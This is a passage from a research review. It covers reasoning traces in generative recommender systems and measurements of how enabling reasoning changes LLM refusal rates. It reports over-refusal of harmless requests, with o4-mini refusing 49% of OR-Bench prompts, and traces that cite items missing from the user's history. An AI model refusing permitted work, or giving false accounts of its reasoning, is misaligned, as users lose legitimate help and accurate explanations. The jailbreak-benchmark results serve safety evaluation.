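The most convincing evidence comes from the three tokens of the ID, which run from coarse to fine. For advertisements, reasoning worsened the rank of the correct first token in 59.4% of cases, the second in 64.4% and the third in 68.8%. For products, the share rose from 58.1% for the first token to 68.0% for the third. A trace that describes someone's interest in coffee equipment may point to the right kind of product, but it can't identify one espresso machine among hundreds.

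A separate team at the University of Virginia and the social media company Snap found a similar limit in *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (He, Collins and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small Qwen3 model to link the IDs of Amazon beauty products with their descriptions. Given an ID, the model then correctly named the second level of the category, such as "Hair Care", for only 28% of products, the full category for 7%, and the exact title for none. A model that describes its items this poorly can't write very precise reasoning about them.

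The same team gave a recommender ideal traces, written with knowledge of the correct product. Its top five included that product 11.7% of the time, but only 5.4% when the researchers deleted the product's category from the trace. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the category, which the model has to guess in ordinary use. When the recommender wrote its own traces, it did no better than a model trained only to predict the next item, whichever of seven kinds of example trace it had learned from. The best of the seven scored 5.26%, compared with 5.33% for the next-item model, a difference that could be chance.

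### Compressing the trace and subtracting its bias

Zhang and colleagues' remedy does not require further training of the recommender. OpenOneRec first writes its usual reasoning trace. A general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then summarizes the trace in one sentence of the form "The current user's preference is …". OpenOneRec uses this sentence and the user's full history to score candidate items, and the researchers call the result the expert score.

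They also hide part of the history, have the model write a new trace from what remains and score the candidates again. Items that do well in this second round probably owe their scores more to general descriptions than to the details of the history. After putting both sets of scores on a common scale, the method ranks items by

final score = expert score − α × weakened-history score

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a popular kettle has an expert score of 1.3 and a weakened-history score of 1.8, while a particular espresso machine scores 1.2 and 0.2. With α at 0.2, the kettle gets 0.94 and the espresso machine 1.16, so the espresso machine moves ahead.

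Across both model sizes and all three kinds of item, the method beat answering with reasoning off by about 1.5% to 12%. Most of the improvement over uncompressed reasoning came from compression. In the smaller model's advertisement test, Recall@5 was 1.78% with reasoning off and 1.14% with it on. Compressing the reasoning trace raised it to 1.83%, and adding the subtraction raised it to 1.91%. Asking the model to write a shorter trace was less effective than compressing a long one, even with the subtraction. Part of the gain may come from the compressing model, which has four times as many parameters as the smaller recommender.

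The remedy is also slow, because the model still has to write the long trace first. With it, the smaller OpenOneRec would need an estimated 31 seconds to recommend advertisements, with a Recall@10 of 3.17%. The larger model scores 3.93% in about 6 seconds with reasoning off, so anyone who can run it would get better results faster that way.

### Training on traces written without the answer

A more lasting solution is to change how the recommender learns to reason. In *Beyond Post-hoc Rationales*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Ye, He and colleagues attribute the loss to three features of earlier supervised fine-tuning and propose an alternative called R2-SFT.

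The first problem is that developers often show the item the user actually chose to the stronger "teacher" model that writes the example traces. The recommender then learns to imitate justifications of a known answer, but it has no known answer when it makes a real recommendation. R2-SFT instead gives its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, only descriptions of the user's past items.

A teacher that doesn't know the answer will sometimes reason towards the wrong item, so the researchers also need a way to discard bad traces. Earlier filters judged the text, for example by asking another model to grade it. R2-SFT instead measures how well a trace helps a recommender predict the correct ID, using its perplexity:

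perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σⱼ log p(cⱼ | history, trace, c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁))

Here c₁ to cₘ are the tokens of the correct ID, and m is 3. If a trace leads the model to give the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 4.6. If a second trace leads to probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 10.8, so the first trace is better. The researchers keep roughly the best half of the traces.

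This measure also shows that letting the teacher see the answer does harm. On the training data, log perplexity was 3.50 for traces from a teacher that had seen the answer and 4.26 for traces from one that hadn't. Over three tokens, this means that traces from the teacher that had seen the answer typically made the correct item about ten times as likely. But when the recommenders had to write their own traces for new users, the order reversed. The recommender trained on traces from the teacher that had seen the answer scored 4.83 and the other scored 4.60, so it typically gave the correct item about half the probability that the other did.

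How well a trace is written, by contrast, barely predicts whether it helps. Ye and colleagues tested three text-based measures, including grades from a language model, and these had an average correlation of 0.07 with the perplexity measure.

The third problem is that long traces leave the item with little weight in training. Ordinary fine-tuning averages the error over every token, so after a 300-token trace, the item's three ID tokens account for 1% of the total. R2-SFT adds a second term that averages the error over the ID tokens alone. With both terms weighted equally, as in the main experiments, the ID tokens account for about half.

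The table compares R2-SFT with the earlier OpenOneRec recipe, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. It gives Pass@32 in per cent.

| Items | Earlier recipe, off | Earlier recipe, on | R2-SFT, off | R2-SFT, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 23.7 | 16.2 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Products | 19.0 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| Videos | 20.4 | 15.7 | 23.8 | 26.3 |

With reasoning on, R2-SFT improved on the earlier recipe by an average of 69%. Much of that gain only recovers the quality that reasoning had lost under the earlier recipe. Compared with its own standard mode, R2-SFT with reasoning gained about 6% on advertisements, 5% on products and 10% on videos.

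Ye and colleagues tested which change mattered most by training smaller versions on half of the reasoning examples and no other data, leaving out one component at a time. The scores are again Pass@32, with reasoning on.

| Version | Advertisements | Products | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 21.2 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| No filter | 20.6 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| No extra weight on the ID | 15.5 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
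| Teacher sees the answer | 12.3 | 10.8 | 20.9 |

Hiding the answer from the teacher mattered most for advertisements and products, while the extra weight on the ID mattered most for videos. The filter had the smallest effect on advertisements and products. For videos, filtering by a language model's grades lowered Pass@32 to 17.5%, which was worse than using no filter.

### Letting the recommender find its own traces

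Reinforcement learning avoids the teacher problem in another way, because the recommender generates its own traces and is trained on the ones that lead to a correct item. But correct items are rare in a large catalogue, so almost no attempts get a reward. To get more correct attempts, the model in Kuaishou's *OneReason Technical Report* generates several traces and then draws K recommendations from each. This adds little computation because an item ID has only three tokens.

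A recommendation that matches one of the user's later choices earns a reward that depends on how varied the K recommendations are:

reward = (number of different first tokens − 1)/(K − 1)

If a trace leads to eight recommendations with five different first tokens, each correct one gets a reward of 4/7, or about 0.57. If all eight share the same first token, correct ones get no reward. This favours traces that cover several of a user's interests. To keep training stable, the developers give incorrect attempts less weight and limit how far each update can change the probabilities, with a tighter limit for the ID than for the trace.

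After training on all kinds of item at once, reasoning mostly did worse than standard mode. The developers therefore trained separate models for videos, products, advertisements and live streams. They say reasoning then consistently beat standard mode, but in their results standard mode did better on products at every list length tested. They then collected the reasoning traces that had led the four models to correct items, removed poor or inconsistent ones, and fine-tuned a single model on the rest. The table gives Recall@64 in per cent before any reinforcement learning and after this fine-tuning.

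| Items | Before, off | Before, on | After, off | After, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Products | 2.96 | 1.65 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| Advertisements | 6.49 | 3.41 | 7.26 | 7.50 |
| Live streams | 15.52 | 14.32 | 18.17 | 18.35 |

Reasoning went from clearly harmful to slightly helpful. Its final advantage was between 1% and 6%, except on videos, where recall is tiny in both modes. Standard mode also improved by 12% or more on every kind of item, so the training contributed far more than the reasoning trace. The highest product recall, 4.34%, came from combining the four models differently, with reasoning off.

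Kuaishou also tested OneReason for ten days in part of its advertising for local services, preparing recommendations in advance to avoid the delay. Revenue rose by 4.5%, and by 8.2% when OneReason's output also fed the existing real-time recommender. The comparison group used only the existing system, so the test can't show how much of the increase came from reasoning.

### Rewarding the sentences that help

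A reward for the final item can't tell a useful sentence from a harmful one in the same trace. It can also leave nothing to learn from, because if every attempt fails, they all get the same score. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Predictive Gains for Generative Recommendation*, address both problems with a method called GainReason. After each sentence, it measures how likely the model is to produce the correct ID:

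ℓⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ log p(cₗ | history, first j sentences, c₁, …, cₗ₋₁)

gain of sentence j = ℓⱼ − ℓⱼ₋₁

L is the number of tokens in the ID, and ℓ₀ is computed from the history alone. Suppose the correct item starts with a probability of 1%. The first sentence raises it to 2%, the second lowers it to 1.5% and the third raises it to 3%. With three tokens in the ID, the gains are about 0.23, −0.10 and 0.23. Training makes sentences like the first and third more likely and those like the second less likely, even if the correct item never reaches the top of the list.

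When Li and colleagues applied this measure to models trained with the usual rewards, about half of the reasoning sentences made the correct item less likely. In one film example, sentences that identified the user's taste for Disney and family animation tended to help, while sentences that misidentified films in the user's history hurt. Some accurate sentences failed to help. The second part of GainReason therefore trains the model to predict the correct item from reasoning traces that had made little difference.

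Turning on reasoning improved GainReason's results by an average of 5.8% on industrial supplies, 2.3% on films and 7.4% on local businesses. Other reasoning recommenders often did worse on films with reasoning on than off. GainReason's gain on films was small in absolute terms. The share of correct items in the top five rose from 5.25% to 5.41%, or roughly 24 more hits in 14,800 tests. The catalogues had only about 3,700 to 15,400 items each, far fewer than Kuaishou's. Scoring the sentences made each training step only about 1% longer than in OneRec-Think, partly because GainReason doesn't have to generate recommendations to compute its rewards.

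### What a model can learn from traces it never writes

Training on traces can improve recommendations even when the model doesn't reason before answering. The OneReason developers compared two sets of training data with the same number of tokens. One had 100,000 examples without traces, and the other had 40,000 with traces and 50,000 without. They tested both models in standard mode. The mixture raised Pass@64 from 1.64% to 1.95% for videos, from 4.38% to 4.86% for products and from 18.12% to 20.32% for live streams. It slightly lowered Pass@64 for advertisements, from 16.08% to 15.84%.

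The *OneReason Technical Report* suggests that the model learns from traces to summarise a long history and pick out the relevant parts, and that it keeps some of this ability when it answers directly. The experiment doesn't establish that mechanism, but it does mean that switching reasoning off in a trained model measures only the effect of writing the trace, not the effect of what the model had already learned from traces.

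### Reasoning without words

If the benefit can remain without the text, the model may not need words. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LatentRec, which feeds a processed version of the network's internal state back in as input instead of writing a token and reading it. During training, LatentRec takes two of these hidden steps and must predict the first token of the correct ID after each one.

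On three sets of Amazon products, LatentRec found the correct item in its top ten 4.0% to 5.0% more often than a version of the same model that wrote reasoning traces. For beauty products, the rate was 6.56%, compared with 6.25% for the version that wrote traces. LatentRec took 0.59 seconds per user instead of 10.80.

But the recommended version of LatentRec is fast because it answers in standard mode, with no hidden steps. Adding one hidden step gave no consistent improvement, and adding more tended to make results worse. The gain came mainly from the extra predictions during training. Without them, the rate for beauty products was only 6.33%. A version that had never seen a written trace also reached 6.56%. For these products, then, the model doesn't seem to need written or hidden reasoning when it makes a recommendation.

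*WhisperRec* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026), from Kuaishou, adds three learned tokens to the model's input. In training, the model first has to write out a teacher's reasoning traces after reading these tokens, which encourages it to store useful information at their positions. It then learns to predict items from the tokens. When it makes a recommendation, it still reads the tokens but writes only the item's ID.

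On data from Kuaishou's local services, WhisperRec's top 64 included the correct ID in 19.9% of cases, compared with 18.2% for OneReason in standard mode and 17.0% for OneReason with written reasoning. The reported relative gains are therefore 9.3% and 17.4%. However, WhisperRec had also learned from better traces. When both models learned from the same traces, WhisperRec's advantage over standard mode ranged from 7.7% to slightly below zero, depending on the kind of trace. The best standard-mode version reached 19.6%, so the hidden tokens themselves may add little.

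The difference in speed is much larger. WhisperRec handled 274 requests per second, almost the same as standard mode, compared with about 16 for written reasoning. A recommender by He and colleagues also replaced the trace, using a few copies of one trainable "pause" token. It was up to 6.2% more accurate than versions that wrote traces, and up to 71.3% faster.

WhisperRec's tokens and these pauses add computation but, like a row of dots in place of a reasoning trace, can't carry the result of one pass into the next. LatentRec's hidden steps can, but they didn't help consistently. These results suggest that predicting the next item rarely requires the long chains of dependent steps that make written reasoning valuable in mathematics.

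### When nobody can read the reasoning

Written traces can help engineers find out why a recommendation failed. The OneReason paper describes a student who watched many videos about the shooting game *Peace Elite* and had once clicked an advertisement for a newer one, *Delta Force*. The correct next item was a *Delta Force* video. Before reinforcement learning, the model considered only *Peace Elite* in its trace. Afterwards, it identified a wider interest in tactical shooting games and used the single click to reach *Delta Force*. An engineer could see from the first trace that the model was thinking too narrowly, but could not see this from three hidden tokens.

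A readable trace can still be inaccurate. Before reinforcement learning, 97.9% of the items mentioned in OneReason's product traces were in the user's history. After the final fine-tuning, only 83.3% were, even though recall on products had more than doubled. GainReason's reward creates a similar risk because it favours any sentence that makes the correct item more likely, even if the sentence is false. Users who read such traces may get a false account of their own behaviour.

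Jiang and colleagues tried to recover readable explanations from WhisperRec's hidden tokens. The recovered text had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.80 with the original traces, where 1 means that the numerical representations of the two texts' meanings point in the same direction. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated users' traces are, since they would share much of their vocabulary. During training, the model also received the user's history as input when it wrote these explanations. If it received the history in the test too, the recovered text could have come from that history rather than from the hidden tokens.

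A company could instead generate an explanation only when a user asks for one. This would take little compute, but the text would come after the choice and might have nothing to do with how the system made it. Short traces might be a better compromise. In OneReason's final model, the first few parts of the trace gave almost all of the increase in the correct item's probability. Stopping there could save compute and still keep a readable text that influences the choice, but the developers leave that for future work.

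## Do models refuse more or less often with reasoning switched on?

Turning reasoning on has no consistent effect on how often models refuse. On a broad set of harmful requests, the refusal rates of four models changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. On harder prompts, three of four open models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, while the fourth refused more often. Refusal rates differ much more between reasoning models and their standard counterparts, but those models also differ in training.

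### The same harmful requests in both modes

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to four models, with reasoning off and on. They took 132 from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and 68 from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The prompts cover 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, defamation and hate. The table gives the share of the 200 prompts that each model declined in its own words, excluding any that a provider's filter blocked.

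| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in number of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% | −2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% | −1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% | +2 |

Chance could easily produce changes this small. If the prompts are not paired, the standard error of the difference for Qwen3-32B is about 4.8 points. The judge model also failed to label up to three responses for a given model and mode, as many as the biggest change in the table.

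A small change in a model's overall refusal rate can hide larger changes in individual categories that cancel out. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 70% to 38% on requests about indiscriminate weapons but rose from 80% to 100% on requests that invade privacy. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 90% to 70% on elections and rose from 92% to 100% on defamation. Each category has only 10 to 13 prompts, and two runs in the same mode might differ nearly as much, so the individual shifts prove little. They suggest, though, that the models refused somewhat different prompts with reasoning on than with it off.

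The experiment had no harmless prompts, so it can't show what reasoning does to over-refusal.

### What the refusals say

Li and colleagues also sorted the refusals by their wording. The model may give no reason, or an ethical one, such as that the request is harmful or illegal. It may also call the request wrong outright, or recommend a better course, such as an honest conversation for someone who wants to manipulate a friend. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of the model's refusals with that feature, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

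| Model | No reason | Ethical reason | Calls the request wrong | Recommends a better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 → 6.7 | 86.8 → 87.3 | 84 → 84 | 57 → 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.3 → 8.9 | 75.4 → 82.9 | 72 → 81 | 48 → 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1 → 1.8 | 91.8 → 91.2 | 82 → 84 | 29 → 34 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9.1 → 14.7 | 86.9 → 80.2 | 61 → 59 | 50 → 46 |

Of the four models, Qwen3-32B changed most. With reasoning on, it explained its refusals more often and moralised more, while GPT-5.3 more often refused without giving a reason. Some of these shifts could be due to chance, since the comparison covers four models and more than a dozen features.

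It isn't clear which style of refusal is better. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that users consider brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than ones that explain or redirect. They also warn that condemning a request can make users feel shamed or provoked, which matters most when they are asking about self-harm.

Reasoning affected the wording less than the choice of model did. Across all the style features, the average difference was 2.0 points between having reasoning on and off, and 8.7 points between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

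### Harder requests, both harmful and harmless

Ri and colleagues tested four open models on difficult prompts, 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless. Of the harmful prompts, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise what the user wants, and 500 came from FORTRESS, a set of expert-written adversarial requests about weapons, terrorism and serious crime. Most of the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

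Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same majority outcome with reasoning on and off, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where the outcome changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning mostly moved towards compliance, wrongly refusing fewer harmless requests but also helping with more harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse. No model improved on both kinds of request. The pattern was broadly the same when the researchers also counted smaller shifts that didn't change the majority outcome, with Phi-4-Reasoning as a mild exception.

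Reasoning can make a model better overall even if it improves only one of the two refusal rates. For example, if reasoning lowers the harmful-request refusal rate by 2 points and the over-refusal rate by 15, the model becomes slightly less safe but much more useful, and its safety calibration rises by 0.13. The finding therefore rules out an improvement on both rates in these four models, but it doesn't rule out a gain on one that outweighs the loss on the other.

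Qwen3-8B has a setting for answering without reasoning, but Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning normally write a reasoning trace before they answer. Making them answer from an empty trace is therefore unusual, and this may explain some of the change in their refusals.

The next table shows Ri and colleagues' rates for the four models with reasoning on. The last column is the first minus the second.

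| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% | 6.0% | 0.07 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% | 21.2% | 0.08 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% | 38.5% | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% | 44.9% | 0.29 |

All four models reason before answering, yet their refusal rates on harmful requests differ by up to 60 percentage points. The models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. The scores are low because the prompts are hard. On easier prompts, the same models refused 88% to 97% of the plainly harmful requests in AdvBench and only 1% to 11% of the harmless ones in XSTest.

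Reasoning seemed to matter more here than in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, probably because of the difficulty of the prompts. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time without reasoning, adding reasoning is unlikely to change the outcome. The model may refuse a disguised request closer to half the time, so even a small influence from reasoning, in either direction, would noticeably change the refusal rate.

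### Longer traces and cautious ones

If reasoning makes a model more likely to comply, longer reasoning might make it more likely still. Ri and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they cut reasoning traces to fractions of their natural length. Most of the models complied more with both kinds of request as the traces got longer, but GPT-OSS-20B refused more. Forcing the models to reason past the point where they would have stopped made little further difference.

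In an earlier experiment, *SafeChain* (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 models with their normal trace, no trace, a very short trace and a longer one than usual. Removing the trace made the answers safest, but lengthening it also made them safer than the default. The paper suggests that a model without a trace can't reason towards an unsafe answer, while a very long trace leaves room to identify the danger. The first explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused far more jailbreak prompts without its trace. Safety scores alone don't show whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

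The content of a reasoning trace can matter more than its length. Ri and colleagues tested SafePath, a method that starts every trace with "Let's think about safety first." Each cell below gives two rates, the first with ordinary reasoning and the second with this opening.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1% → 31.8% | 6.0% → 13.5% | 0.07 → 0.18 |
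| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4% → 69.3% | 21.2% → 49.1% | 0.08 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7% → 68.1% | 38.5% → 71.9% | 0.14 → −0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5% → 77.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% | 0.29 → 0.29 |

The researchers conclude that such methods make models safer but also lead them to refuse more harmless requests. All four models did refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. In Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, the refusal rate rose more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, so their safety calibration improved. Phi-4-Reasoning, however, ended up refusing harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

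### Reasoning models and their standard siblings

*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* tests 18 models and compares a reasoning model with a standard one in each of five families. The manuscript names no authors, but *Phongsakon Mark Konrad CV* lists it as by Konrad and S. Ayvaz and under review for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Each of the three test runs used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard set that includes cybercrime, harassment and misinformation, and 100 harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

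Each cell in the table gives the standard model's rate and then the reasoning model's, except in the last column, which gives the difference in safety calibration with its 95% interval. A positive difference means the reasoning model did better.

| Standard → reasoning model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference in calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 85% | 24% → 14% | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) |
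| Qwen 2.5 72B → QwQ 32B | 75% → 78% | 3% → 4% | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% → 91% | 32% → 39% | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct → Thinking | 95% → 89% | 31% → 46% | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini → o4-mini | 90% → 96% | 7% → 49% | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) |

Only DeepSeek R1 was clearly better than its counterpart. Konrad and Ayvaz treat the Gemini pair as a tie because the gap is smaller than 0.14, the smallest difference they expected to detect reliably. A smaller difference can still be real, and the pooled interval for Gemini excludes zero. But the interval included zero in two of the three separate runs, so the evidence for a decline is moderate.

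DeepSeek R1's lead may also depend on temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The main test used a temperature of zero. In a smaller test at 0.7, R1 refused 28% of harmless prompts instead of 14%, and its safety calibration fell from 0.71 to 0.60. None of the other four models in the smaller test changed by more than 0.05. That test did not include DeepSeek V3, so it is unclear how much of the lead would remain at 0.7.

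Konrad and Ayvaz compared the Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models prompt by prompt. The models disagreed on 13% of harmful prompts and 33% of harmless ones. The Instruct model was right in 103 of these 140 disagreements and the Thinking model in the other 37. Since the two may be separate releases, differences in their later training could explain much of the gap.

When Konrad and Ayvaz told o4-mini to answer directly, it stopped writing a reasoning trace and its safety calibration fell from 0.45 to 0.22. We might have expected an improvement, because o4-mini scores 0.36 below the related model GPT-4.1 Mini. Comparisons between related models can therefore be badly misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash also stopped writing a trace, but its score barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.52.

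Even o4-mini's drop may come from the instruction rather than the missing reasoning trace. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini kept reasoning despite the instruction, and their scores still fell by 0.31 and 0.28.

### Why another large study favours reasoning models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, using about 22,000 prompts and 56 jailbreak techniques. According to Konrad and Ayvaz, it concluded that reasoning models are generally safer. They attribute the disagreement to the paper's use of attack success rate, which doesn't count wrongful refusals.

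Their ranking changes considerably when refusals of harmless prompts also count. Among the 17 models in the main comparison, o4-mini ranks 3rd when only harmful requests count, because it refuses 96% of them, but 16th on safety calibration, because it also refuses 49% of the harmless prompts. GPT-4.1 Mini rises from 7th to 1st. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) similarly avoids judging models only on harmful requests by reporting a separate score for helpfulness on harmless ones.

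But the choice of measure explains less of the disagreement than Konrad and Ayvaz suggest. They write that the same reversal occurs in the Qwen3 and Gemini pairs, but in both pairs the reasoning model also refused fewer harmful requests than its counterpart, so it does worse on either measure. Across the five pairs, the reasoning model does better in three when only harmful requests are counted and in two when both kinds are counted, though in one of those two the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The choice of measure changes which model does better only in the OpenAI pair.

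The rest of the disagreement probably comes from what each study tested. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* used only open models, while four of the ten models in these five pairs are proprietary. It also used jailbreaks heavily, and Ri and colleagues found that reasoning models from different developers can respond to those very differently.

Whether o4-mini is the safer choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. It refuses harmful requests 6 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1 Mini does, and harmless ones 42 points more often. If both kinds of request are equally common, o4-mini is better only if helping with a harmful request is more than seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If harmless requests of this sensitive kind are 20 times as common, helping with a harmful one would have to be more than 140 times as bad. That could be a reasonable view for requests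 about biological weapons, but it is harder to defend for requests to write a misleading article.

### Everyday requests

Konrad and Ayvaz also ran a smaller test with harmless prompts closer to ordinary use than those in OR-Bench. They used 25 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 25 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They chose harmless messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier had flagged by mistake.

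| Family | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 and QwQ | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Gemini | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini and o4-mini | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On these prompts, the reasoning model's safety calibration matched or beat its sibling's in every family. The standard error is about 0.14, so the differences could be chance, but there is no sign of the large losses from the main test. o4-mini's score of 1.00 means it refused all 25 harmful requests and none of the 25 harmless ones. Its true over-refusal rate on messages like these could still be as high as about 11%, since a model with that rate would have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of refusing none of the 25. Even that rate is far below the 49% it refused on OR-Bench.

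People who ask a chatbot ordinary questions would therefore probably notice little difference in refusals between these reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts. The difference is more likely to affect people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous, such as security researchers, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards.

### Current models and their filters

The newest broad comparison is the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026. The index covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. It focuses on harms that almost everyone condemns, including attacks on computer systems, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement.

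The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals. If this is an ordinary weighted average, it ranks models as a weighted version of safety calibration would. A cautious model such as o4-mini would then do better than it does when both errors count equally. With the rates Konrad and Ayvaz measured, o4-mini would overtake GPT-4.1 Mini once the weight on harmful requests exceeded 0.875.

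The index is less useful for isolating the effect of reasoning because Artificial Analysis tests proprietary and open models differently. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, with any filters in place, and runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. This approach reflects what a determined user could get from each model, but a gap between a proprietary model and an open one may come from the filter rather than the model.

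A filter can also make reasoning's effect on refusals look smaller than it is. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 70% of harmful requests without reasoning and 50% with it. Its developer then adds a filter that blocks 80% of harmful requests, and the model refuses the rest at the same rates as before. Together, the filter and the model stop 94% of harmful requests with reasoning off and 90% with it on. Reasoning still lowers the model's own refusal rate by 20 points, but a test of the whole service would show a drop of only 4.

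## Is the decision to refuse made before or during the reasoning?

For most requests, a model's internal state before it writes any reasoning already indicates whether it will refuse. But on some borderline requests, the same model refuses after one reasoning trace and complies after another, and the first sentence of the trace can determine which it does. These findings are compatible because the first comes from predicting outcomes across thousands of prompts and the second from running each prompt many times.

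### Predicting a refusal from the first token

A transformer computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, for each token it processes. Ri and colleagues tested whether the state at the first token of the reasoning trace predicts whether the model will refuse. They ran each of four open models once on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts and recorded whether it refused. They trained a simple classifier, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability of refusal, and tested it on prompts not used in training.

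The classifier's AUROC (called AUC in recommender studies) was between 0.840 and 0.948. This is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a prompt the model refused than to one it answered, so guessing gives 0.5. When the classifier sorted prompts into refusals and compliances, its average accuracy on the two groups was 76% to 88%.

The first word of the trace predicted almost nothing by itself. A classifier given only this word scored about 0.6 at most for the other models and exactly 0.5 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, as it would if every trace began with the same word. Most of the information must therefore come from what the network computed while processing the prompt. When Ri and colleagues applied their method to the prompt itself, the signal was weak through most of the text and rose sharply near the end.

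### How little changes after the first fifth

Ri and colleagues also measured how much the outcome still varied once the model had written part of its trace. For each shortened trace, they took the share of refusals among eight answers, q, and applied the formula described earlier, 4q(1 − q). They call the result the continuation variance. It is about 0.44 when one answer in eight differs from the others, and would average 0.875 if a coin toss decided each answer. With the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as more of the trace was kept. An average of 0.2 would result if slightly under half of the shortened traces produced one differing answer in eight and the rest produced none.

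The researchers conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome, but their measure supports this less directly than it seems to. It shows only that answers drawn from the same shortened trace agree with each other. A prompt that got eight refusals at 20% of the trace and eight compliances at 100% would have zero variance at both points, even though the outcome had changed. Some outcomes evidently do change later, since most of these models complied more often as the traces got longer. Coin tosses are also an easy standard to beat, because many prompts would get the same outcome whatever the trace contained. The variance may therefore have been low before the model wrote anything.

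In a second test, of apparent changes of mind, Ri and colleagues had each model write four traces for each of 500 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch between refusal and compliance. For each switch, the researchers then drew 100 answers from the trace cut off just before it and 100 from the trace cut off just after it.

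About 74% of the switches came when the outcome was already fixed, meaning that at least 95% of the answers drawn before the switch went the same way. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect. Some of those may still have had an effect, because with 100 answers on each side, a refusal rate near 50% would have to move by about 14 points to count as significant.

Qwen3-8B switched back and forth more often than GPT-OSS-20B, averaging 1.20 switches per trace compared with 0.32. But about 8% of Qwen3-8B's switches had a significant effect, compared with about 28% of GPT-OSS-20B's, so more frequent switching does not necessarily have more influence on the outcome.

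### The same request with different traces

Yamaguchi and colleagues asked the opposite question, whether different traces for the same prompt lead to different outcomes. They used five traces per prompt and five answers per trace. For the main comparison, they added 500 borderline prompts to the original 1,946 because some models refused nearly all of the originals. A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

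If the reasoning trace affects the answer, answers from one trace should vary less than answers from several. The table gives the average standard deviations the researchers found.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

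Small samples cause part of this fall. If the model complies in one of 25 answers and refuses in the rest, the overall standard deviation is 0.196. When the answers are grouped by trace into five sets of five, one set has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the other four have zero, which averages 0.08. Grouping therefore cuts the figure by more than half even if the one compliance was pure chance.

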